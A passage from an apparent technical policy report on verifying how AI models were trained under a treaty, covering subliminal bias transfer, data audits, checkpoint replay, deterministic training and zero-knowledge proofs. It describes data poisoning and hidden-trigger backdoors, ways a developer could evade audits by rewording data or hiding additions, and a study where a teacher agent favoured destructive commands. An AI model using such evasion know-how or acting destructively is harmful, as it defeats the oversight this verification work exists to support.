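In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that training data can change a model's behaviour even when, unlike a harmful document, it seems to contain nothing B could recognise. They called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment and repeats it. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and then ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format, and fine-tune a second model, the student, on the rest. The student then names "cat" as its favourite animal more often than it did before.

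Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and for some animals in a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned the Alibaba model on sets of 10,000 examples and found the effect for more animals, but it was fragile. In one series of experiments, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when the conversation opened with the same standing instruction as in training, and in 12.9% without that instruction.

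The effect also disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights. It appeared only with LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them. They could not check whether this explains the results for OpenAI's models, because OpenAI doesn't give details of its fine-tuning procedure.

Biases can also pass from teacher to student through ordinary text, which gives a Verifier more reason to worry than number sequences alone would. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (Jürß and Liò, 2026) builds on a more realistic experiment that Draganov and colleagues published earlier that year. In that experiment, a teacher with a bias, such as a fondness for Catholicism or New York, writes short answers to ordinary questions, and the researchers delete every explicit reference to the bias. A student trained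 on the remaining answers still acquires the bias, even if it belongs to a different family of models from the teacher. Draganov and colleagues tried many ways to filter out the bias, including inspection by AI models, but none worked reliably, even when the inspector knew which bias to look for.

In these experiments, teacher models passed on preferences and habits to student models. None passed on a laboratory finding about a virus through text on another subject, so the experiments do not show that A could smuggle BDL-4 knowledge into a model this way. They matter more for rules about behaviour, because a student can inherit a preference or habit that no inspector would find by reading its training data one example at a time.

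### When a machine wrote the data

A simpler problem with machine-generated text is that A's developer could train a teacher model on BDL-4 files, use it to write new training material, and declare only the new material. B would find no copy of a forbidden file, even though the new text might contain the same facts in other words. The treaty would therefore need a rule on whether a summary of a BDL-4 measurement is itself BDL-4 data.

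Developers appear to be able to reword training data with very little loss in model performance. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on either original texts or paraphrases by another model, and AI judges scored the models' answers. On medical abstracts and papers from PubMed, the score was 53.9 before fine-tuning, 55.9 after training on the originals and 60.9 after training on the paraphrases. The researchers conclude that paraphrasing preserved the data's usefulness.

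### Four ways to audit contents

Baker and colleagues list four methods for checking that a dataset is what its owner claims: analyzing token statistics, tracing samples to their origin, measuring a reference model's performance on the data, and having an AI model inspect the data. They present these methods as support for other checks and do not think any of them would be enough for verification on its own.

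The least demanding experiment is to count how often each token occurs and compare the results with the counts normal for the declared type of data. If A declared a corpus of English news and a tenth of it was genetic sequence, the counts would show it. They might also reveal large amounts of encoded text, but they would not reveal 250 documents in a corpus of normal size. Baker and colleagues warn that regional languages, new techniques and unusual applications can make an honest dataset look strange.

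A more refined statistic can detect some of the bias that Draganov's inspectors missed. Jürß and Liò converted each answer in a dataset into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, subtracted the equivalent for answers from unbiased models, and averaged the differences over the dataset. They then found the 20 terms in a large vocabulary that were closest to that average. When they could compare against an unbiased version of the teacher, those terms included one related to the true bias for 97% of the datasets, and one related to any given wrong bias 7% of the time. When they did not know the teacher, the figures were 57% and 11%. The method therefore works much better if A identifies the model that wrote its data. A biased teacher wrote every answer in these datasets, which made the task easier than finding a small biased portion in an otherwise clean corpus.

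To trace its data, A would take a random sample of its documents and show where each came from. It could point to a document's position in a well-known public dataset, ask a supplier to confirm the sale, or hand over the program that generated the text. This would expose material that A could not explain, and might let A account for most of a corpus without arguing over every file in detail. But a file with a genuine origin can still be forbidden, as when a developer downloads a published paper on immune evasion. Suppliers can also lie, and someone can plant material in a public dataset before A uses it. Baker and colleagues suggest accepting only public datasets above a certain age, so that planting material would take too long to be worthwhile, but this would make the model less up to date.

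Tracing is hardest for machine-generated data. A program that calls a language model to generate data is only as trustworthy as that model (the teacher), so B would want to know what the teacher was trained on. If another model generated the teacher's training data, B would have the same question about that model. Each earlier model adds another corpus to audit, and A may regard the teachers as some of its most valuable secrets.

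B could run a trusted reference model over A's corpus to measure how familiar the text is to that model. A language model makes fewer errors, and so has a lower loss, on text that resembles its own training data. Encrypted files or biological sequences disguised as prose would probably have a high loss, but so might text in a rare language. Machine-written text is likely to have a low loss because it tends to follow patterns that other language models also learned, so a low loss is weak evidence that people wrote the text.

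Chen and colleagues tried the reverse approach. They trained a "canary model" on harmful text and flagged documents that it predicted much better than an ordinary model did. This could catch a reworded virology paper that shares no exact phrases with the original. It could miss a new class of hazard unlike anything in the canary's training data, and B would need a collection of dangerous text to train the canary.

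Inspection by an AI model comes closest to having an expert read everything, and it can apply a written definition of the forbidden class. Chen and colleagues compared several detectors on artificial documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions did best, scoring 0.96 on F1, a measure that reaches 1 only if a detector finds every harmful document and raises no false alarms. Running it on the entire corpus was too expensive, so the team used it to review documents that a cheaper detector had flagged. The model they trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the harmful questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect this happened because real documents differed from the artificial ones in the test.

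Today's models are much stronger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and would probably recognise more. False alarms would still be a burden, because an inspector that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless documents would flag about 10 million in a corpus of a billion. B would have to settle each case with A or leave it unsettled.

A stronger reader also helps less when no single example contains the problem. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) describes a test on agents, models that carry out tasks by issuing commands. The teacher model preferred destructive commands, and the researchers filtered these out before training student models on its work. They then added an AI auditor, which caught all five destructive examples planted to test it, passed all three harmless ones, and found one bad record among the 1,200 in the filtered data. Removing that record did not reduce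 the transfer, which averaged 41.8% across three students, compared with 35.5% before, though the students varied so much that the increase means little. When the teacher had learned to be destructive only after a trigger phrase, its students did not inherit the behavior.

The four methods would be more useful together. A could trace most of its corpus to old public sources, and B could concentrate its AI inspectors on the remainder and on anything that looked statistically odd. Baker and colleagues add that inspectors could store the data securely and search it again when methods improve. A developer who expected to pass today's audit could still fail one five years later, which might deter violations that take years to produce a benefit.

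The table assumes, generously, that B has full access to the right corpus.

| Kind of rule | What reading the data could establish | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude a broad subject, such as virology | Whether the corpus contains a substantial amount of text on it | Isolated passages in other documents, and what the model can do when a prompt supplies the subject |
| Exclude a narrow class of files, as A promised | That the corpus contains a forbidden file, if the search finds one | That it contains none, especially if a model has reworded the files |
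| Include certain data, such as a safety dataset | That the agreed files are present | How strongly they affected the model, and whether later training undid the effect |
| Meet a standard for most of the data | An estimate of the share that complies, from a random sample | The contents of the rest, which could easily include 250 harmful documents |
| Stay below a ceiling on computation | The size of the corpus, which is one part of the calculation | The size of the model and how many times it went through the corpus |
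| Exclude data that plants hidden behaviour | Documents that openly display the behaviour, and some biases spread across a whole dataset | Unfamiliar triggers, and traits that no single example displays |
| Follow a training practice, such as hiding a model's reasoning from graders | Signs of a breach in stored fine-tuning examples | What the graders saw during reinforcement learning |

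## Re-running parts of a declared training run

Even if B reads A's whole declared corpus and finds nothing forbidden, it can't be sure that this corpus produced A's model. B could settle the question by repeating the whole run, but that would take about as much computing as the original. As Choi and colleagues point out, a government that checked every model this way would need as much computing capacity for audits as all AI developers combined. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to learn enough from repeating small parts of a run.

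### From proving ownership to proving the data

The idea began as a way to settle disputes over who owns a model. In 2021 Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, in which a developer saves checkpoints during training and later gives them to a Verifier along with the data and settings. The Verifier loads one checkpoint, trains it on the data the developer says came next, and checks whether the result is close to the next checkpoint. Someone who had stolen only the finished weights would not have this training history. Other researchers soon found ways to forge histories that early versions of the method accepted.

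Proof-of-learning only has to stop forgers who spend less on computing than the original training cost. That limit is reasonable when the forger is a thief who wants to avoid the cost of training, but a state that has broken a treaty may be willing to spend far more to hide the breach. Proof-of-training-data, which Choi and colleagues proposed in 2023, therefore has to defeat any computationally feasible forgery.

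They break this down into two conditions:

- Faithfulness: the Verifier should be able to detect checkpoints that could not have come from the declared training.
- Uniqueness: even with a long time to search, the Prover should not be able to find a different dataset that would honestly lead to the same final weights.

A forged training history can still match when its steps are re-run, because more than one history can lead to the same final weights. A's developer could declare almost finished weights as the starting point and then train them briefly on clean data. Every step that B repeated would match, but B would learn nothing about how the developer obtained the starting weights.

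### Replaying one segment

The checkpoints divide a run into segments. To replay segment i, B starts from the declared checkpoint Wᵢ₋₁, trains on the data declared for that segment and obtains its own weights, Ŵᵢ. It then compares these with the declared checkpoint Wᵢ:

error = ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ ÷ ½(‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖)

The double bars stand for the distance between two sets of weights. The formula divides the gap between the two results by the average distance the weights moved during the segment. If A's run and B's replay each moved the weights 10 units and finished 0.1 apart, the error is 0.01. The segment passes if the error stays below an agreed tolerance, which must allow for small numerical differences between honest runs.

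Replay can also expose some false claims about training practices. For example, if A's developer had trained a model towards a text but declared gradient ascent away from it, B's replay would move the weights in the opposite direction from the actual training.

### Signs of which data came last

Replay is expensive, so Choi and colleagues looked for cheaper signs that a model had trained on the declared data. They found that language models do especially well on text they have just trained on, and that this advantage gradually fades. They measure it with a memorisation score for a piece of text d and a set of weights W:

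M(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d

Held-out text is similar material that the developer kept out of training. A positive score means the model predicts d better than it predicts held-out text on average. The jump in the score during segment i is M(d, Wᵢ) − M(d, Wᵢ₋₁), and it should be larger for text from that segment than for other text. Computing the jump requires running the model but not training it.

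To test this, the team trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which divided the run into 18 segments. On average, the model had memorised each segment's data most strongly at the checkpoint immediately after that segment. The same pattern appeared in Pythia, a family of public models whose developers published the exact order of the training data.

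The pattern was clearer in larger models. In the Pythia model with 1 billion weights, it was visible even when the team sampled only 0.1% of the training data. It weakened towards the end of training, and by then it was hard to see in the model with 70 million weights. This matters because a developer might prefer to add forbidden data late, when less training remains to dilute its effect.

The scores can also show whether a developer skipped data that it claimed to have used, which would help B check a rule requiring a safety dataset. B first finds the level that 10% of jumps for held-out text fall below. Text that the model trained on should rarely fall that low. If 4% of the declared text falls below that level, the developer can have skipped at most about 40% of the segment. This is only an upper limit, so a high figure is a reason to replay the segment but doesn't prove cheating. In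 the GPT-2 experiments, the test distinguished complete segments from segments with only 5% of the data missing. It did not give a useful limit for the smallest Pythia model.

### Fixing the starting weights and the order of the data

Memorisation tests help with faithfulness, but uniqueness requires taking some choices away from the Prover. A dishonest Prover who can choose the starting weights can place them close to the finished model, and one who can choose the data during training can craft or reorder examples so that each step moves the weights towards a target.

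Choi and colleagues prevent this by deriving the random seed for the run from the dataset itself:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

Here H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the items in the dataset, and ∘ joins strings together. The developer chooses r, a short random number, so that it can run several experiments on the same data. Publicly known programs then turn the seed s into the starting weights and the order of the data.

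If A changes one character in one file, it gets a different seed, different starting weights and a different data order. A therefore has to settle the contents of every file before it can know what the weights will be when training reaches any of them. That makes it very hard to craft a file that pushes the weights in a chosen direction.

B can confirm the order by sampling text declared for a segment and counting the pieces whose jump in memorisation exceeds the corpus median. If the order were wrong, about half would exceed it. Chance alone would produce 70 or more out of 100 only about once in 25,000 tries.

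The team argues informally, but does not prove, that a forger could not search for a convenient seed. The argument assumes that runs with different starting weights usually end far apart, which is true of most large neural networks but not of every model. Developers would also have to adopt the scheme before training, so a model that already existed when A and B signed their agreement could pass only if its developer had happened to follow the same procedure.

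### The whole check and what it caught

Choi and colleagues combine these tests into one procedure. In the pathogen case, B would:

1. Confirm that the last checkpoint is the model A declared.
2. Hash the dataset and work out the seed, the starting weights and the order of the data.
3. Confirm that the first checkpoint matches those starting weights.
4. Sample about 1% of the data in every segment, then check the order and estimate how much A could have skipped.
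5. Look for sudden changes in the held-out loss or in how far the weights moved.
6. Replay every suspicious segment, along with some chosen at random.

The random choices are necessary because if A had added data to every segment, none of them would look unusual next to the others.

The new tests in this procedure require as little as 1.3% of the original training computation, excluding all replay. B computes losses on four samples, each equal to 1% of the data, and computing a loss takes about a third as much computation as training on the same text. In the GPT-2 experiment, each segment made up 5.6% of the run, so replaying one segment would take about four times as much computation as those tests.

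The team also tried to defeat its own checks. In one attack, it joined the first half of one training run to the second half of another. The weights jumped at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no lasting memorisation of the data from before it. The team then tried to hide such a jump by fabricating intermediate checkpoints, each a blend of the weights on either side of the jump. Their held-out loss looked normal, but they failed the memorisation test.

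Undeclared additions were harder to find. The researchers increased the text in a single segment by either 50%, using web text, or 5%, using computer code. The memorisation test found nothing, because a Verifier can't test text it doesn't know about. But the weights moved unusually far during that segment, and replaying it revealed the addition. In the smallest Pythia model, replay could detect an addition of 1/32.

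A more careful developer could drop some of the declared data to make room for the extra data, so that the weights moved a normal distance, but it would then risk failing the test for skipped data. It could also briefly use a lower learning rate than it declared, which makes each step smaller. Choi and colleagues accept that their method would miss a modest amount of extra data in a small number of segments, which is the kind of violation that A's promise rules out.

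### How many segments to replay

Suppose that a fraction f of the segments is false and B replays n of them, chosen at random after A has committed to its transcript. If replay always exposes a false segment, B's chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 5% of segments are false, replaying 60 segments chosen at random has about a 95% chance of including at least one false segment. If only one segment in 1,000 is false, the chance falls to about 6%.

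The formula doesn't depend on the length of the run, so this method suits rules about large amounts of data. If a run has 10,000 equal segments, replaying 60 of them takes 0.6% of the original computation and will probably catch a developer who falsified 5% of the segments. B could use this method to check that most of the training followed the declaration.

Shorter segments do not make it easier to catch a violation that fits into one of them. Each replay takes less compute, but the false segment is also a smaller part of the run. B has to replay 95% of the segments to have a 95% chance of drawing the false one, whether there are 1,000 or 10,000.

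A single training step could hold all 250 of the documents a developer would need to plant a backdoor. The documents total about 420,000 tokens, and each of the 18,000 steps in the GPT-2 run used 491,520.

Teaching a model a new subject probably takes much more data, but that may still be a tiny share of a run. O'Brien and colleagues tried, with little success, to retrain their filtered models on 305 million tokens, less than 0.06% of the original training text. If a developer packed that many tokens into as few segments as possible, B would find them only about 3% of the time by replaying 60 random segments. B's best chance would be to notice that the weights had moved unusually far in those segments.

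Random replay can therefore give B good evidence that A followed a rule about most of the data, but much weaker evidence that A followed a rule forbidding even a few files. A small chance of being caught might still deter A if the consequences were severe, but B could not treat a clean result as proof that A had kept its promise.

### Why honest runs differ

All this assumes that B can tell a false segment from an honest one. Two honest runs with the same code, data and seed can still end with slightly different weights, because computers round numbers.

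Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, adds the other 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. AI chips keep more digits, but they split long sums into thousands of parts, and different chips add the parts in different orders. Training repeats such sums an enormous number of times, and each step builds on the result of the last.

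One response is to measure how much honest runs differ and allow for it. *OVIG* does this for post-training that a customer has outsourced, using gradients, the numbers that determine how each step changes the weights. It measured how far gradients differed when honest training was repeated on ten kinds of graphics chip, and set the limit for deployment at three times those differences. Auditors replay randomly chosen intervals of the training and reject any whose gradients differ by more than the limit.

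None of the attacks tested in *OVIG* succeeded, including those designed by someone who knew the limit and stayed within it. Verification added 14.3% to the computation, not counting the work of setting the limit. But *OVIG* is designed to catch only departures from the declared training that change the gradients enough to notice. It also relies on an honest majority of auditors and on financial penalties, which would probably deter a company more than a government.

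Honest developers would sometimes fail the check too. When the designers applied a limit set on one dataset to training on another, the check wrongly rejected up to 1.1% of intervals. At that rate, if errors were independent, an honest developer facing 60 replays would have nearly a 50% chance of at least one false alarm. In most of the other tests the rate was 0.1% or lower, which would mean a false alarm in at most about 6% of such audits. A and B would need to agree in advance to repeat a failed test before either treated it as a violation.

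### Making every step repeatable

In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) at the company Gensyn removed the numerical differences instead of allowing for them. They wrote software that makes different kinds of chip produce the same result, down to the last bit.

The software adds numbers in one fixed order on every chip. It rounds after each multiplication and again after the following addition, whereas some chips combine the two operations and round once. It treats numbers extremely close to zero as zero on every chip, because Apple's graphics chips already do so. It computes each random number directly from the seed and the number's position, so the result doesn't depend on how a chip divides its work.

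The team then fixed the order of the training data and the order in which machines combine their results, so that neither depends on how many machines take part. This allows one computer to repeat a step that originally ran on a whole cluster. It works through each chip's share in turn, adds the results in the original order, updates the weights and compares their hash with the published one.

They used this method to train a language model with 1.61 billion weights on 400 billion tokens. The run took 80,957 steps on 48 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The company published the data, the code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and regular hashes of the training state. It also released a program that lets anyone audit a step on an ordinary processor, a consumer graphics card or an Apple computer.

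B would no longer need a tolerance, so A could not hide a small change inside one. If A's developer had added a single undeclared document to a step that B replayed, the hashes would almost certainly differ. The sampling problem remains because B learns nothing about a step that nobody replays. Donaghy and colleagues write that the whole run produces a single hash that proves the model was trained as declared, but this is true only if auditors have checked every step.

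They suggest sharing the work among many volunteers. For most of the run, a step took 28 seconds on 48 chips, so a single H100 would need roughly 22 minutes to repeat it. Repeating the whole run on one chip would take more than three and a half years. Auditors could divide the steps, but together they would have to do about as much computing as the developer did.

The fixed order of operations also made training much slower. On the same six servers, standard optimised software processed about five times as many tokens per second. The gap was closer to seven times when the comparison included hashing, which took about 6 seconds per step. A developer in a close race would be reluctant to accept such a delay unless its rivals had to accept it too.

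The project was also unusually open. A's developer would not publish its corpus and checkpoints, so B would have to run the replays somewhere that protected them, such as a cluster that both states trusted. B would also want to examine the software, which the company describes as proprietary, since a flaw in it could affect both the original run and the replay.

### Recording every update

*Training Witnesses*, also from September 2026, describes a method that needs fewer resources and is meant to help researchers prove how they trained their models. The developer's own machines repeat some of the work during the run, under the control of a program that the developer is supposed to be unable to alter.

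At every update, the program records fingerprints of the current weights, the optimizer's stored values and the batch of data. After the update runs, it records fingerprints of the result. A number derived from these records then determines whether the program repeats the update using the declared code. In the main tests, it repeated 1% of updates. The developer commits to the result before this number is generated, so it can't behave honestly only on the updates that will be checked.

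The program signs each record, includes a hash of the previous one and then replaces its signing key. If someone later removed or changed a record, the hashes would no longer match the records. B can check the chain of records from beginning to end without storing all of it at once.

A normal hash of every weight at every update would be too slow, so the program multiplies each table of weights by a fixed, much narrower table and hashes the smaller result. If the narrower table has 10 columns, any change that leaves the hash the same must alter at least 11 weights in the same row of a table, so a cheat can't hide a change to just a few weights. When the program repeats an update, it also compares one weight chosen at random, which is more likely to expose a change the more weights it affects.

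*Training Witnesses* also stores a short hash of every passage of a set length in the training data. To check whether A used a particular passage, B hashes it and searches the records for a match. A match is evidence that the passage was in the training data, which would help verify compliance with an inclusion rule. If there is no match and the chain is sound, that exact passage was not in the recorded data.

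B could do this search without showing A its list of dangerous sequences. But B could then search for anything else, including documents whose use A regards as a trade secret. The search would also miss reworded files. The designers claim protection against false statements that a developer left something out, but only when the Verifier has both the training data and the model.

With the recording, training a model with 2.02 billion weights took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory as without it. These tests ran on two H100 chips, so they do not show how the method would perform on the thousands of chips used for a leading model.

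In the experiments, the method almost always detected undeclared data in the amounts that earlier research had found were enough to poison a model. However, the researchers spread their changes evenly through the run, which made many updates false. If only one update is false, the chance that the program repeats it is 1%. The chance of detection reaches 95% only when about 300 updates are false. A change made to leave the fingerprint the same could be even harder to catch, although the method's designers tried and failed to construct one for a small model.

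The scheme also depends on several assumptions that two rival states might not accept:

- The developer can't extract or alter the program that signs the records. In the tested version, the program's protection comes from disguised code running on the developer's own machines.
- The Verifier has the complete starting weights. If the developer begins from an existing model, the records cover only the new training and not what came before.
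- The developer gets one attempt for each registered run, and stopping early counts as a failure. Otherwise it could restart until no check happened to catch it.

The last condition could be awkward for large projects. Donaghy and colleagues had to restart their run several times because of engineering problems and completed it in seven parts. A treaty would need a way to distinguish such interruptions from attempts to avoid a check.

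The disguised program is the most serious weakness. The designers asked an AI agent to forge a convincing record, and it had not succeeded after eight hours. They did not commission a full professional security audit and do not claim that the protection is complete. A's government could assign a large team of specialists to the same task for months, on computers it controls. The designers also describe a version that replaces the disguised code with a cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly. Zero-knowledge proofs could provide this, but they would require much more computation.

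### Larger models and reinforcement learning

The models in these experiments are small. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so the run by Donaghy and colleagues used about 4 × 10²¹ operations. That is less than half the monitoring threshold in MIRI's draft agreement and about a thousandth of the estimate for DeepSeek-R1. The language model used to test *OVIG* was somewhat larger, at 4 billion weights, but the tests covered only additional training of part of it. The memorisation tests may be easier on larger models, since the pattern became clearer with size. But larger models will also have larger checkpoints, and replaying their training will take more computation.

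B may also lack suitable hardware. Choi and colleagues note that a Verifier must be able to reproduce segments of the original run, which could be impossible if A uses its own specialised chips. They suggest that A could repeat a chosen segment itself, saving checkpoints much closer together. B would then choose one of these shorter segments, and the two could repeat the process until B could afford to replay the segment. This would save B money, but A would have to keep its chips available for audits.

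Reinforcement learning is harder to verify this way because a developer can't hash episodes that the model has not generated yet, and so can't use them to fix the seed and the order of the data in advance. For this reason, Choi and colleagues said in 2023 that their procedure did not apply to reinforcement learning. They offer a variation for data that arrives in batches, with a new seed for each batch. The developer must have each complete batch before training on it, and each batch must be large enough that nobody could search for a convenient order.

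One possible solution is to record every episode and its score, then treat the record as data. B could replay an update and confirm that those episodes and scores produced the new weights. But this would not show that the model wrote the episodes or that the grader gave those scores. A developer could insert text about a forbidden virus and label it as the model's own work.

To rule that out, B would have to repeat the episodes as well as the updates. Small rounding differences could then have large effects, because a language model writes one token at a time, and if rounding changes one token, everything after it may change too. The kind of exact arithmetic that Donaghy and colleagues used might prevent this, but they tested it on pre-training, not reinforcement learning. It also would not help if an episode involved a website or another outside system that had since changed.

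Even a perfect replay can miss a breach of a training practice. If B had repeated the episodes in which Anthropic's reward code had access to the model's reasoning, it would have reproduced the error and obtained matching weights. To discover the breach, B would have had to inspect what the code passed to the grader.

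## Cryptographic checks that keep the data hidden

To replay A's training, B needs a computer that holds A's data and checkpoints, which A wants to keep secret. With a zero-knowledge proof, A's developer does the extra computing itself and gives B a file that proves a statement about the hidden data. B checks the file on its own machines and learns nothing about the data beyond that statement.

B has to trust only the mathematics and its own checking program, not A's chips or software. If the proof needs no live exchange, A can send the same file to every other state in the agreement. But making such a proof takes far more computation than the training it describes, so replay is still the less demanding option.

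### What the developer commits to and proves

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical arrangement. Before training, the developer publishes commitments to the dataset, the starting weights and the training program, including its settings. After training, it commits to the final weights. It then proves that it knows data matching the dataset commitment, and that running the declared program on this data turns the starting weights into the final ones.

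A proof system has to offer three guarantees, which Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, define roughly as follows:

- Completeness: if the statement is true, an honest developer can produce a proof that an honest Verifier accepts.
- Soundness: a dishonest developer with realistic computing power has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted.
- Zero knowledge: the proof reveals nothing except that the statement is true.

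Completeness would spare A the false alarms that rounding differences can cause in replay. B would be protected by soundness, even against an opponent with a government's budget. Liang and colleagues put the security of their own system at about 127 bits, so a forger would need roughly 2¹²⁷ operations, more than any state could perform.

### Proving one training step

A very simple model might have a single weight, w, and predict by multiplying its input by w. Suppose the weight is 2, and the developer trains on an example with input x = 3 and correct answer y = 9. The model predicts 6, so its error is −3. If the loss is the square of the error, the gradient is 2 × (−3) × 3 = −18. With a learning rate of 0.01, the new weight w′ is 2 + 0.18 = 2.18.

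To prove this step, the developer must show that it knows numbers that satisfy four equations:

- p = w × x (6 = 2 × 3)
- e = p − y (−3 = 6 − 9)
- g = 2 × e × x (−18 = 2 × −3 × 3)
- 100w′ = 100w − g (218 = 200 + 18)

It must also show that 2 and 2.18 match its commitments to the weights before and after the step, and that the example (3, 9) belongs to the committed dataset. B sees the commitments and the form of the equations but none of the numbers.

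Suppose the developer had actually trained on (3, 12), an example from outside the dataset, which would make the new weight 2.36. If the developer used (3, 9) in its proof, the equations would require a new weight of 2.18, not 2.36. If it used (3, 12), it couldn't show that the example belonged to the dataset, so no choice of numbers would satisfy every condition.

The proof system combines the equations into polynomials, so B doesn't have to check them one by one. If even one equation is false, two polynomials that should be equal will differ. Different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points, so comparing them at a random point almost always exposes the error. Akgül and colleagues choose from about 2²⁵⁵ points, so even two different polynomials of degree one billion would agree at a random point at most about once in 2²²⁵ tries.

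Real models need many more equations. Proof systems work with whole numbers, so the developer has to scale and round every weight, for example by turning 2.18 into 218. Some functions, such as exponentials, have no simple equation, so the developer looks up their values in a public table and proves that each value came from it. Most optimizers also keep running averages of past gradients, and the developer has to prove that it updated these correctly. One training step for a model with a billion weights can therefore involve billions of equations, and a full run has tens of thousands of steps.

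### From whole training runs to single evaluations

Garg and colleagues published the first practical proofs of training in 2023, for logistic regression, a simple statistical model that sorts cases into categories. In a summary, *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, team member Policharla (2024) writes that a developer could prove that its dataset had certain statistical properties, that it had trained the model on this dataset, and that it had used the same model to answer every customer's query. For a 4-gigabyte dataset, the proof added about 4,000 times the work of training.

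zkDL, from the same year, and Kaizen, from 2024, extended such proofs to neural networks by proving the gradient calculations in each step. According to Liang and colleagues, Kaizen took about 15 minutes to prove one step of VGG-11, an image classifier with 10.1 million weights. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026), in *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, estimate that proving every step of VGG-11's training over 150 passes through the data would take 118,671 hours, or more than 13 years.

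Proofs can also cover some training practices. Another 2024 system, Confidential-DPproof, lets a developer prove that it used a training method that limits what a model can reveal about any single training example. The process took about 100 hours for a model with 41,000 weights, and the Verifier had to stay online throughout.

Akgül and colleagues reduced the work by proving only fine-tuning with LoRA. They proved that the developer started from a public model and trained a small addition to it, using the declared settings and examples from a committed dataset. They merged the proofs for individual steps into one that B can check in about a fifth of a second. When they changed the learning rate or another setting without declaring it, the proof failed.

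At the fastest main setting, proving 10,000 steps one after another would take just under two days. That would be practical for a treaty, but the paper doesn't name the base model or give its size, so it is hard to know how the method would perform on a leading model. The system also accepts small rounding differences, and allowing larger ones makes proofs faster but weaker. Because the proof starts from the public model, B learns nothing about the data used to train that model.

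*ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) tries to establish only where the data came from, without proving any training steps. A trusted authority, such as a hospital, signs a description of an approved dataset. The developer fine-tunes a model and commits to the change in its weights. The developer then proves that the signature is valid, that the committed change equals the new weights minus the old ones, and that a short fingerprint of the change was computed correctly.

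None of these conditions involves a gradient. If an authority signs a clean dataset but A's developer trains on BDL-4 files instead, the developer can still subtract the old weights from the new ones, compute the fingerprint and satisfy every condition. Namazi and colleagues claim that a valid proof ties the model to the approved data, but their formal definition of a forgery covers only descriptions that the authority never signed. B would learn that the developer holds a signed description and a changed model, but not that training on the described data caused the change.

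The reported speeds also need independent confirmation. The paper lists the same three pairs of timings twice, once for 8, 16 and 32 model layers and once for one, two and three datasets. It also reports a proving time of 0.8 to 1.5 seconds in its own tests but 122 seconds in its comparison with other systems.

Liang and colleagues also leave out training and prove only how a finished model performs. The developer commits to a checkpoint, the auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves the committed model's loss on it. Because the commitment comes first, the developer can't adjust the model to suit the test. The computation required doesn't depend on how long training took, and the estimated proving time for a model with 13 billion weights was 131 seconds. That estimate adds up separate measurements of the main operations, using artificial data and a passage of 512 tokens.

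B could use this method to measure how well A's committed model predicts virology text, but the result wouldn't show how the model had learned the subject. The developer also sees the test text, so B couldn't use a dangerous passage without handing it over.

The table compares the systems. The figures for Garg and colleagues and for Kaizen come from Liang and colleagues.

| System | What the developer proves | Model size | Proving time | Proof size |
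|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues, 2023 | It trained a logistic regression model on the committed data | About 1,000 weights | 10 minutes, plus an hour for the commitment | 350 MB |
| Kaizen, 2024 | It carried out the training steps of a neural network correctly | 10.1 million weights | 15 minutes per step | 1.63 MB |
| Namazi and colleagues, 2025 | It holds a signed dataset description, and the model's weights changed by the committed amount | 8 billion weights | 0.8–1.5 seconds, or 122 seconds | Not reported |
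| Akgül and colleagues, 2025 | It fine-tuned a public model on committed data with the declared settings | Not reported | 17–31 seconds per step | 4.1 MB for the merged proof |
| Liang and colleagues, 2026 | A committed model has a stated loss on text the auditor chose | 1.1–1.5 billion weights | 41–59 seconds per evaluation | 17–20 MB |

### What a proof might cost for a leading model

zkDL can reportedly prove each update to a network with 10 million weights in under a second. A model with a trillion weights is 100,000 times larger. If proving time grew in proportion, proving each update would take up to 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. Gensyn's fully repeatable training run had 80,957 updates. Proving that many at this scale, one at a time, would take up to about 250 years.

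This estimate is rough, partly because it depends so much on the starting figure. Kaizen's test network was almost the same size as zkDL's, but Kaizen took 882 seconds per update. The same scaling would then give nearly three years per update for the trillion-weight model.

Proving time also depends on how much data each update processes. Gensyn's run averaged about 5 million tokens per update. When Akgül and colleagues doubled the length of their training texts, proving took about 2.4 times as long, so the estimate could be too low for longer texts.

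Other factors could make the estimate too high. A developer that has saved the weights after each update can prove many updates at once on separate machines, which shortens the wait but not the total work. Proving time may also grow more slowly than model size. In the evaluations by Liang and colleagues, it rose only about eightfold for a model 104 times larger, though those evaluations didn't require proving any gradients.

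A could avoid most of the computation by proving only some updates, which B would choose at random after A had committed to the whole run. This would keep the data hidden, but B would be as likely to miss a few false updates as with random replay. A and B could also use secured hardware to keep the data secret, but B would then have to trust the chips.

### Checking what a committed dataset contains

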